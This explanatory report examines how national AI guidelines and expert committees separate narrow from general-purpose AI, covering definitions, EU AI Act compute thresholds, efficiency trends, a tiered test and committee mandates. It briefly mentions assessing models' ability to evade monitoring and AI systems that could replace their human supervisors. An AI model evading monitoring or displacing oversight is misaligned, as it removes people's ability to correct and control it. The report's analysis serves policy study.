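# General versus narrow AI in national governance guidelines and expert committee advice

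## What narrow and general AI are, and what a national guideline can decide

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task, or a small set of related ones, and its developers build and assess it for that work. Older documents call this "weak AI". A general-purpose system can do many different kinds of task, or people can adapt it to do them. National guidelines on AI are official documents that set principles or priorities without the force of law. A guideline can leave out general-purpose systems, discourage them, accept them on conditions or call for a ban. Arguments over that choice go wrong when people use "general AI" for several different things, or treat decisions about spending, regulation and prohibition as one decision.

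### Two systems

AlphaFold, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that strongly affects what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. Given the order of the amino acids, AlphaFold compares it with related sequences and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, along with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. It can do little else, so a biologist could not use it to summarize the literature on the same protein.

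This narrowness made AlphaFold easy to judge. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results from a 2020 contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) reports that the company had dissolved the dedicated team, though the database and prediction server remain open to the public. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, was not surprised by the breakup, because DeepMind had picked a problem where success or failure would be clear, and it had succeeded.

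But the contest covered only part of structural biology. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and Moult says nobody has fully solved the problem of predicting those shapes. Other groups have kept building narrow systems for this field. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas of proteins generated by a tool called ESMFold2. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company launched by DeepMind, says its new system was more than twice as accurate as the latest AlphaFold on one hard test of how proteins bind small molecules.

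A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained differently. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, so that it picks up a broad base of information, and then refine it, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Nobody has to list the tasks in advance, because users set the task by describing it in ordinary words. The same model can draft a contract and then look for the fault in a computer program.

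Records of use show that people apply general-purpose AI systems to many kinds of work, but unevenly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an analysis of millions of conversations with Claude in which coding and writing made up nearly half of all use. Another third was a mix of professional work such as data analysis, research and administration. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) maps Claude use and workplace ChatGPT use to the 41 broad work activities in the US government's catalogue of occupations. ChatGPT ranked high for making decisions and interpreting information, and Claude ranked high for advising and teaching. People rarely used either for negotiating, caring for others or directing staff.

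Anyone drafting a guideline faces two complications. The first is that a model and a product are different things. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other parts. A company can build a narrow product on a general-purpose model, such as a customer-service assistant that only answers questions about parcels. The second is that narrowness comes in degrees. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the program from proteins to DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, and it beat specialised tools in all but one category. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose in the Safety Report because people can adapt such models to several other jobs in biology. In ordinary usage it is still narrow, since those jobs are closely related. A guideline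 that borrowed the Safety Report's list would therefore have misclassified the standard example of narrow AI as general-purpose. How a legal text can draw the line, with definitions or with thresholds of computing power, is a separate problem.

### Breadth and level

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to do anything else. The term "general-purpose AI" refers only to range. The Safety Report's glossary defines it as AI that can handle various tasks, in contrast to AI built for a single function or field, and sets no standard of performance.

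Artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds a standard of performance, and definitions differ on what that standard is. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set a lower standard in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They require AI that can do *most* cognitive work as well as humans, which they take to include most of the economically valuable work that people do remotely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, measure AGI by most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains, and warn that it is a family of related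 concepts with no single threshold. A workable middle definition is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

The definition of general AI can change forecasts of its arrival by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Forecasts have since moved earlier, so these dates are of little use now, but drafters should notice the 69-year gap between two targets that a newspaper might both call "human-level AI".

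Superintelligence, the next level up, usually means a system far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks. The Singapore glossary defines it more strictly, as a system that can do *any* cognitive work at far beyond human level. The glossary adds that its definitions apply only to its own use of the terms.

A system can therefore be general-purpose without matching people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), issued in September for the model the American company sells as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports gains in coding, office work and scientific reasoning, but rates the model "well below" the company's own researchers and engineers in AI research. Anthropic was judging its own product, though outside testers at the evaluation group METR reached findings consistent with that judgement. People disagree about whether the newest models are AGI. *Fable 5.2 is the New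 Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Ethan Mollick calls the November successor "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. It is much harder to dispute that these models are general-purpose. So a guideline that covers only AGI may miss every product on the market, depending on whose definition its drafters had in mind, while one that covers general-purpose AI includes ordinary chatbots, even poor ones.

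### What to build, what to regulate, what to forbid

Once the terms are settled, a government still has three decisions to make: what the state should fund, build or buy; what to regulate, meaning which duties to place on the companies and public bodies that make or use AI; and what to forbid.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A ministry can spend its whole research budget on narrow systems without deciding whether a bank may use a language model. States regulate medicines that they neither invent nor manufacture, and they can also regulate AI that they did not develop. A ban requires more of a government than a spending preference does, because someone has to be able to tell whether a given system falls under it.

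Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A country that cannot afford this may also favour narrow systems for that reason alone, in which case its guideline is not evidence that general systems are dangerous.

Official positions on general-purpose AI mostly come down to one of four, or to a mixture:

1. Leave general AI out of scope. The document deals with narrow systems and takes no view on the rest.
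2. Favour narrow systems. The state steers money, data and purchasing towards them, and general systems stay lawful.
3. Permit general systems with duties. Companies may build and sell them if they meet conditions, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents.
4. Prohibit systems beyond a stated line. The line might be a level of capability, an amount of computing power or a kind of design, and whatever falls short of it escapes the ban.

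A guideline that covers only narrow AI does not necessarily oppose general AI or consider it harmless. The Singapore Consensus has the opposite scope. It covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but this exclusion does not imply opposition to self-driving cars or a belief that they are harmless.

The four positions can overlap because they concern different decisions. Velland, an invented country, has no company able to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its guideline puts the entire public research budget into narrow systems that read X-ray images, forecast demand on the electricity grid and spot crop disease. Its hospitals and law firms already pay for language models from foreign suppliers, and an act of parliament requires those suppliers to hand over their safety tests and report serious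 incidents. Velland can consistently favour narrow systems and permit general ones with duties, because the guideline covers its own budget and the act covers other people's products. A headline saying that Velland "has chosen narrow AI" would describe only its research funding. Parliament could also ban the training of any system above some level of capability, and Velland would then hold three of the positions at once. It would contradict itself only if it both permitted and prohibited the same system.

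### Guidelines, laws, committees and regulators

Velland states its preference for narrow systems in a guideline but imposes duties through an act, and that difference matters as much as what the two texts contain. No court will fine a company for ignoring a guideline, which takes effect through government funding and purchasing and through people who choose to follow it. A law binds everyone it names, carries penalties for a breach, and usually takes another vote in parliament to change.

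A guideline's recommendations may later become law, or they may not. In the Safety Report, which covers evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, including the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated that year. They also found that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

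A government or an international organisation appoints an expert committee to advise it, and may ignore the advice. A regulator has legal powers. Depending on the law, it can demand documents, carry out inspections, impose fines or take a product off the market. Some expert committees tell governments what to build or avoid, while other expert bodies make no recommendations. The panel behind the Safety Report, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and ranks research problems instead.

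In Velland, a committee might advise a ban on superintelligence. The ministry's guideline might soften this to a preference for narrow systems. Parliament might then pass an act that imposes only a duty to report incidents, and the regulator would enforce only that duty. A foreign newspaper could quote any of these as Velland's position, but a company would have to obey only the act and the regulator.

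Committees also work more slowly than developers. Sarma and colleagues note that the first Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year because capabilities had advanced too quickly for an annual cycle.

### General models in December 2026

General-purpose AI already exists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reports that, in tests before its release, one general-purpose model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers, into a form that a computer can check. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 65 on its index, ranking it first of 74; the median for comparable models is 40.

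The same breadth extends to dangerous subjects. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that the previous version could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the company sells the model to the general public only with extra safeguards in those areas. Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In July, Bengio and colleagues reported estimates in the Singapore Consensus that these models trail the leading ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability in question. If that holds, a ministry that starts a guideline now and takes a year to finish it will publish when anyone can download, for free, a model that does much of what the best model could do in November 2026.

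## How a rule can separate narrow systems from general ones

A rule that treats narrow and general systems differently needs a test that officials can apply to a particular product and that companies can apply to their plans before investing in them. Drafters can choose from five tests: what the developer intends the system for, how wide a range of tasks it performs, how much computing power was used to train it, how well it does on tests of capability, and how far it acts without supervision. Only the range of tasks measures generality itself. Drafters use the others as stand-ins because they are easier to check or more closely related to the risks that worry regulators.

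The European Union has written several of these tests into a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### Intended purpose

For AI systems, much in the Act depends on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This test is easy to apply, because an official can start by reading the manual. It also suits narrow systems well. If a company sells a program for spotting fractures in X-rays, it is clear what to test it on.

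The provider of a general model cannot list all its uses, and has a motive to list few. A company could market a large language model as a tool for drafting emails, but customers would still use it to write computer code.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as those that lack adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The provider of an image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by leaving this use out of its marketing. Similarly, the amendment treats a part as a safety component if its purpose is to protect people's health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In both cases, lawmakers kept the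 test of stated purpose but added one based on what the system can do.

### Range of tasks

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without reference to its purpose. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market, and other developers can build it into a variety of systems. The definition includes, as a typical case, models that learn from large amounts of data by predicting missing parts of it. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before a market release.

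This is close to what people ordinarily mean by "general", but tasks have no natural unit, so they are hard to count. A radiology program that looks for 14 conditions does one task or 14, depending on how they are counted. A translation program for 100 languages does one task, or 9,900 if each direction between two languages counts separately. The Act gives no number, and a number would not help much with a language model, because users keep finding new uses for it after release.

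In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a shortcut for identifying general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language can be written or spoken, according to the Commission's summary of the guidelines. The criterion includes outputs because a model that can produce language or pictures on request can usually do many different tasks.

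The criterion is only indicative. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of narrow tasks. A model limited to such tasks is outside the definition even if it meets the criterion. A smaller model that does not meet the criterion can still be inside the definition if it is competent at a broad range of tasks. The legal test therefore remains the range of tasks, and the criterion indicates to companies how the Commission is likely to classify a model initially.

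The level of the compute threshold still matters to many companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² and then raised it tenfold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that may exceed it.

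### Training compute

Compute appeals to drafters because a company can work it out before training starts, with one line of arithmetic:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct each parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

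The table applies it to three models that the American company Meta released in 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | Under 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Between the lines |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ |

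The smallest of these models can chat, summarise, translate and write simple code. It is general in any ordinary sense, though not very good, yet it falls just short of the 10²³ threshold. It would have been at eight times the threshold in the draft.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks, including loss of control over the model, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

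The 2026 amendment, in force since July 27, changed neither the definition nor the 10²⁵ threshold. In the Act's article of definitions, it changed only the entry for "safety component" and added two entries for company sizes. It left the article on systemic risk unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent website's list of the amendment's 11 changes, includes no change to the definition or the threshold. The 10²³ figure was never in the Act. It is in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without a new law. The Act also lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, which is faster than ordinary legislation.

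Compute is an imperfect measure of generality because it does not reflect what the arithmetic was for. The formula also covers only one pass of ordinary training, so it omits later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. It also omits distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and so benefits from the compute used to train the larger model.

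### What efficiency does to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within three Llama families, where Meta had kept the method the same and changed the size. They credited better algorithms with any improvement in the leading models that compute could not explain.

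At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, about 2.8 × 10²³ after two, and less than 10²³ after a little over two and a half. A model with abilities that lawmakers once treated as a systemic risk could then reach the market without meeting even the indicative criterion for being general-purpose.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates from their three families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the families differ in how much extra compute helps. At those rates, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 4 × 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used threefold a year, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses the idea that many new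 methods help a great deal in very large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. If so, a developer working near 10²³ FLOP would not get the full efficiency gains seen at the frontier, and the lower threshold would remain useful for longer than the simple division suggests.

The direction of this trend is much more certain than its speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that hardware delivers about 1.3 times more computing per dollar each year. It concludes that anyone who monitors compute to detect a given capability has to keep expanding what they monitor, or monitor broadly from the start.

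In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification noted in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. If a frontier model of late 2026 did need just under 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would bring the compute needed for the same ability under the EU's 10²⁵ line in about 15 months.

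According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish, also at Anthropic, said that a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if used alone, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, outside regulation. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed a California safety law. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

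David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, so smaller developers would bear costs that rich laboratories can absorb. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, at least for Anthropic's models. The worry about small firms remains, because training budgets grow while the threshold is fixed, and more ordinary models cross it every year. A fixed threshold can thus become both too strict for mediocre models and too lax for efficient ones.

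### Measured capability

A capability threshold would not drift like this if anyone could measure capability well enough to set one. The scale that Ho and colleagues built is probably the closest thing to such a measure. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its number.

A single number hides how a model's abilities vary across tasks. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Such a number is also the wrong way to separate narrow systems from general ones, because a chess program has no score on most of the benchmarks, and two models with equal averages may differ a good deal in breadth. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no available scale has equal steps. One degree Celsius is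 the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say the same of one point of AI capability. A legal threshold only needs the scale to rank models correctly, but a rule that relied on the size of a jump between models would need equal steps.

Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and answers leak into training data. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that a low score could once show that a model was not dangerous, but that by early 2026 this was failing because models were scoring near the top of the tests. In November the evaluators at METR reached a similar view. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also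 getting harder to measure. Timing is another problem, because a developer can calculate compute in advance but can't test a model until it exists.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using an earlier measure, pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Laboratories would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss misses everything the model learns afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against 149. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5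 and o3 is in the opposite direction from what loss would predict.

Anthropic would rather check a combination of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does. These checks are sensible for assessing danger, but officials can't use them to determine whether a system is narrow or general.

### Autonomy

The Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels" of autonomy, so the presence of autonomy cannot separate narrow systems from general ones. A high level of autonomy cannot separate them either, because some narrow systems have it. A self-driving car drives for hours with nobody steering, and a trading program may place thousands of orders unsupervised.

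Autonomy does track how much a system does before a person can step in. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks an AI completes at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues matched it to their capability scale and found that the time horizon of leading models had been doubling about every five months. This measures what a model can do alone, not what people let it do. In a chat window, a language model waits for the user after every answer. The same model may work through the night if it is connected to a browser and a loop that feeds its results back in. A buyer can make that change after the sale, so a regulator who tests autonomy has to test the system as people use it, and test it again when they use it differently.

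### Three hard cases

Suppose a delivery company builds the parcel assistant mentioned earlier on a large language model and sells it for that one use. Under the EU definition, the model stays general-purpose however it is marketed, while officials judge the assistant separately, by its purpose. If the delivery company trains the model further, it may take on the duties of a model provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's indicative criterion, which is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the table on 10 billion tokens of customer letters would take 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute, so the duties would stay with the original developer. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone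 oversees most products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the delivery company bought its model from another developer, so it answers to a national authority. These legal categories do not settle the technical question of whether the assistant has narrow abilities or has general abilities and only behaves narrowly.

ESM3 is a protein model with 98 billion parameters. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's lower threshold. It would count as general-purpose on compute alone, but the condition on outputs excludes it because it generates proteins rather than text or images. Excluding it is right if the aim is to identify general models, but perhaps wrong for a government worried about biological weapons. President Biden's executive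 order of October 2023, since revoked, deliberately treated biological models more strictly. It required developers to report most models to the government above 10²⁶ FLOP, but those trained mainly on biological sequences above only 10²³.

A hospital might join several narrow systems, such as a speech transcriber, a translator, an X-ray reader and a scheduling program, behind one screen. Each part is narrow, but the whole does many jobs. EU law has a category for general-purpose *systems*, but such a system must be based on a general-purpose model, so a bundle of narrow models never qualifies. Compute gives no clear answer either, because four models at 5 × 10²² FLOP each are all under the 10²³ line but together are at twice the line. A better test is whether the bundle can take on a job that none of its parts was built to do. Fifty fixed tools on one menu cannot, so there is little reason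 to call them general. If a large language model reads the user's request and picks the tools, the bundle can, but then it contains a general-purpose model and the ordinary rule applies.

### Aguirre's three-part test

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre focuses on a combination of traits rather than a single measure, reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and arguing that the danger lies where autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high. A system with one or two of these traits can be a very good tool, but one with all three can replace the people who would have supervised it.

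Each trait has a working definition. Autonomy is strong if the system carries out long, consequential tasks without much oversight. Generality is strong if it has a wide scope, does things that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new tasks. Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at what it does best, and for a general system that has to hold across a broad range. AlphaFold is strong in intelligence, a self-driving car in autonomy, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in generality. The duties rise with the count:

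| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No duties | No duties |
| 1 | Strong in one | No duties | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Approved safety case with stricter guarantees, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
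| 4 | Above a compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risks stay below an agreed level. The cap (10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the system) is the only part of the scheme based on compute alone.

Aguirre's approach handles the hard cases better than any single dividing line. ESM3 is strong in one trait at most, so its developers could train it freely, and officials would review its uses before release. The hospital's bundle would be judged as a whole. The approach also avoids the mistake of treating excellence at one task as a step towards AGI.

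However, the rule depends heavily on the word "strong", and deciding whether a system is strong requires the same flawed tests of range, capability and autonomy. Counting traits also gives each one the same weight. A narrow program that designs toxins at expert level is strong only in intelligence, so its developers would have no obligations until they wanted to release it.

Models have become more capable since 2025. Aguirre used GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy or strong intelligence. Claude Fable 5.2, with its 30-hour proof conversion and its results in physics, is at least on the border of tier 3, though it is debatable whether it matches experts across a broad enough range. The compute cap might not apply to it. A government that adopted the tiers now would have to start by applying them to products already on sale.

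## How expert committees reach a position

A rule like Aguirre's needs a definition of "strong", and governments often refer such questions to an expert committee. Before the members begin deliberating, other people have written their mandate, chosen them and set their deadline. Each of these decisions can limit the committee's conclusions about general AI.

Three bodies took very different positions on general AI. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019 that mention AGI only in a footnote. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 that deals mostly with general-purpose systems but does not advise states to build or avoid them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called in November 2024 for a national programme to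 build AGI.

### Mandate

The European group had to produce a set of ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and a separate set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU's institutions and member states. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes both in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission specified that the guidelines would not be binding, and Smuha thinks critics were wrong to blame the group for this. That seems fair to the members, but guidelines for practitioners are better suited to advice on how to build AI well than to advice on what nobody should build, which is mainly a question for legislators.

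The UN panel has a stricter mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter thematic briefs. The panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research. Under these terms, it could not tell a government to prefer narrow systems, however strong the evidence. Military AI is also outside its remit, although defence may be where some governments have their strongest reasons for wanting general systems.

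The *International AI Safety Report* began with a similar restriction. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by the report's chair, Bengio, traces its mandate to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 30 countries, the EU and the UN agreed to commission it. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, covered only general-purpose AI because it was advancing so quickly. This was a sensible way to limit the work, but it makes the report a poor guide to whether a narrow system could do the same job more safely than a general-purpose one.

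### Members

The Commission chose 52 people from 28 countries for its group. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including industry associations, compared with four ethicists and ten consumer or civil-rights groups. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic specialist in data protection, while the software company SAP was in effect represented three times.

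Smuha's defence is that the Commission wanted the group to include people who would have to apply the guidelines, and that no bloc could impose its views because the group adopted texts by consensus. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a consensus rule still lets a bloc keep a sentence out fairly easily, even though it makes adding one hard. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but calling one on an ethics document would have made the split public.

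Outsiders also could not easily check members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Even Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, receives some funding from technology companies, although its analyst Daniel Leufer said it had criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for regulation.

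The UN's written rules are stricter. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must continue to do so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) did not mention "balanced geographic representation" in the clause that set up the panel. Negotiators added it before the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August.

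The choice of members was more contentious. The Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and that the Assembly approved the final 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the selection "nontransparent" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". Her second objection does not fit the panel well, because its mandate forbids it from dictating anything.

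Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, although companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most members therefore come from places that mainly buy or adapt such models. As one would expect, the panel's report covers access, languages and dependence on foreign suppliers at length, whereas a panel drawn in proportion to computing power would probably have started with other issues.

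### Definition

In December 2018 the European High-Level Expert Group on AI published a short paper on terms, *A definition of AI*, alongside its draft guidelines. The paper describes a general AI system as one that can perform "most activities that humans can do" and a narrow system as one that performs one or a few specific tasks. It classes all the AI then in use as narrow.

These definitions leave a large gap between them. A program that can do several hundred things, some of them badly, is neither narrow nor general in this sense, and today's large language models started out in that gap. In February 2019, while the group was revising its draft, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without being trained specifically for any of those tasks, though it did none of them well. Because the group had defined general AI as something close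 to AGI, it had no category for GPT-2, and any concern about generality had to look like a concern about the distant future.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines general-purpose systems by the range of tasks they can perform, as the Safety Report does, so its definition includes products already on sale. The UN report focuses mainly on these systems, but notes that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits if the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions can put the system to use.

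Its definition of AI as a whole has drawn more criticism. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and says that modern ones all learn from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this description leaves out the developers, and traces the wording through earlier documents. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the phrase in its 2023 revision. The EU's AI Act kept the idea that somebody designs a system to operate with some autonomy, while the UN panel left out both design and objectives. The European group's 2018 definition, which Salvaggio does not include in the comparison, fits the trend, since it begins with "systems designed by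 humans".

Salvaggio worries that a definition in which the system does everything encourages policies aimed at the system and makes it easier to overlook the company that built it. Salvaggio is mostly right about the wording, and also notes that no human appears in the definition. That is true of the quoted passage, though in the next sentence the panel mentions learning from "human cultural traces" such as texts and code. The people who produced those traces only supply data, so the developers are still missing. It is harder to show that the omission matters in practice, because the panel's definition imposes no duties on anyone, and Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel names decisions about design and deployment as the primary drivers of harm.

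Salvaggio also finds that the report's case studies tend to use large language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. The executive summary partly fits this pattern. Its leading examples of benefit are AlphaFold and the early detection of breast cancer, and its examples of harm include chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs. But the United Nations panel also credits AI agents with speeding up the discovery of materials more than tenfold in automated chemistry laboratories, and general-purpose AI with reducing paperwork in healthcare. If the pattern were stronger, the report would lead readers to favour narrow systems even though the panel made no recommendation.

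### Evidence and deadlines

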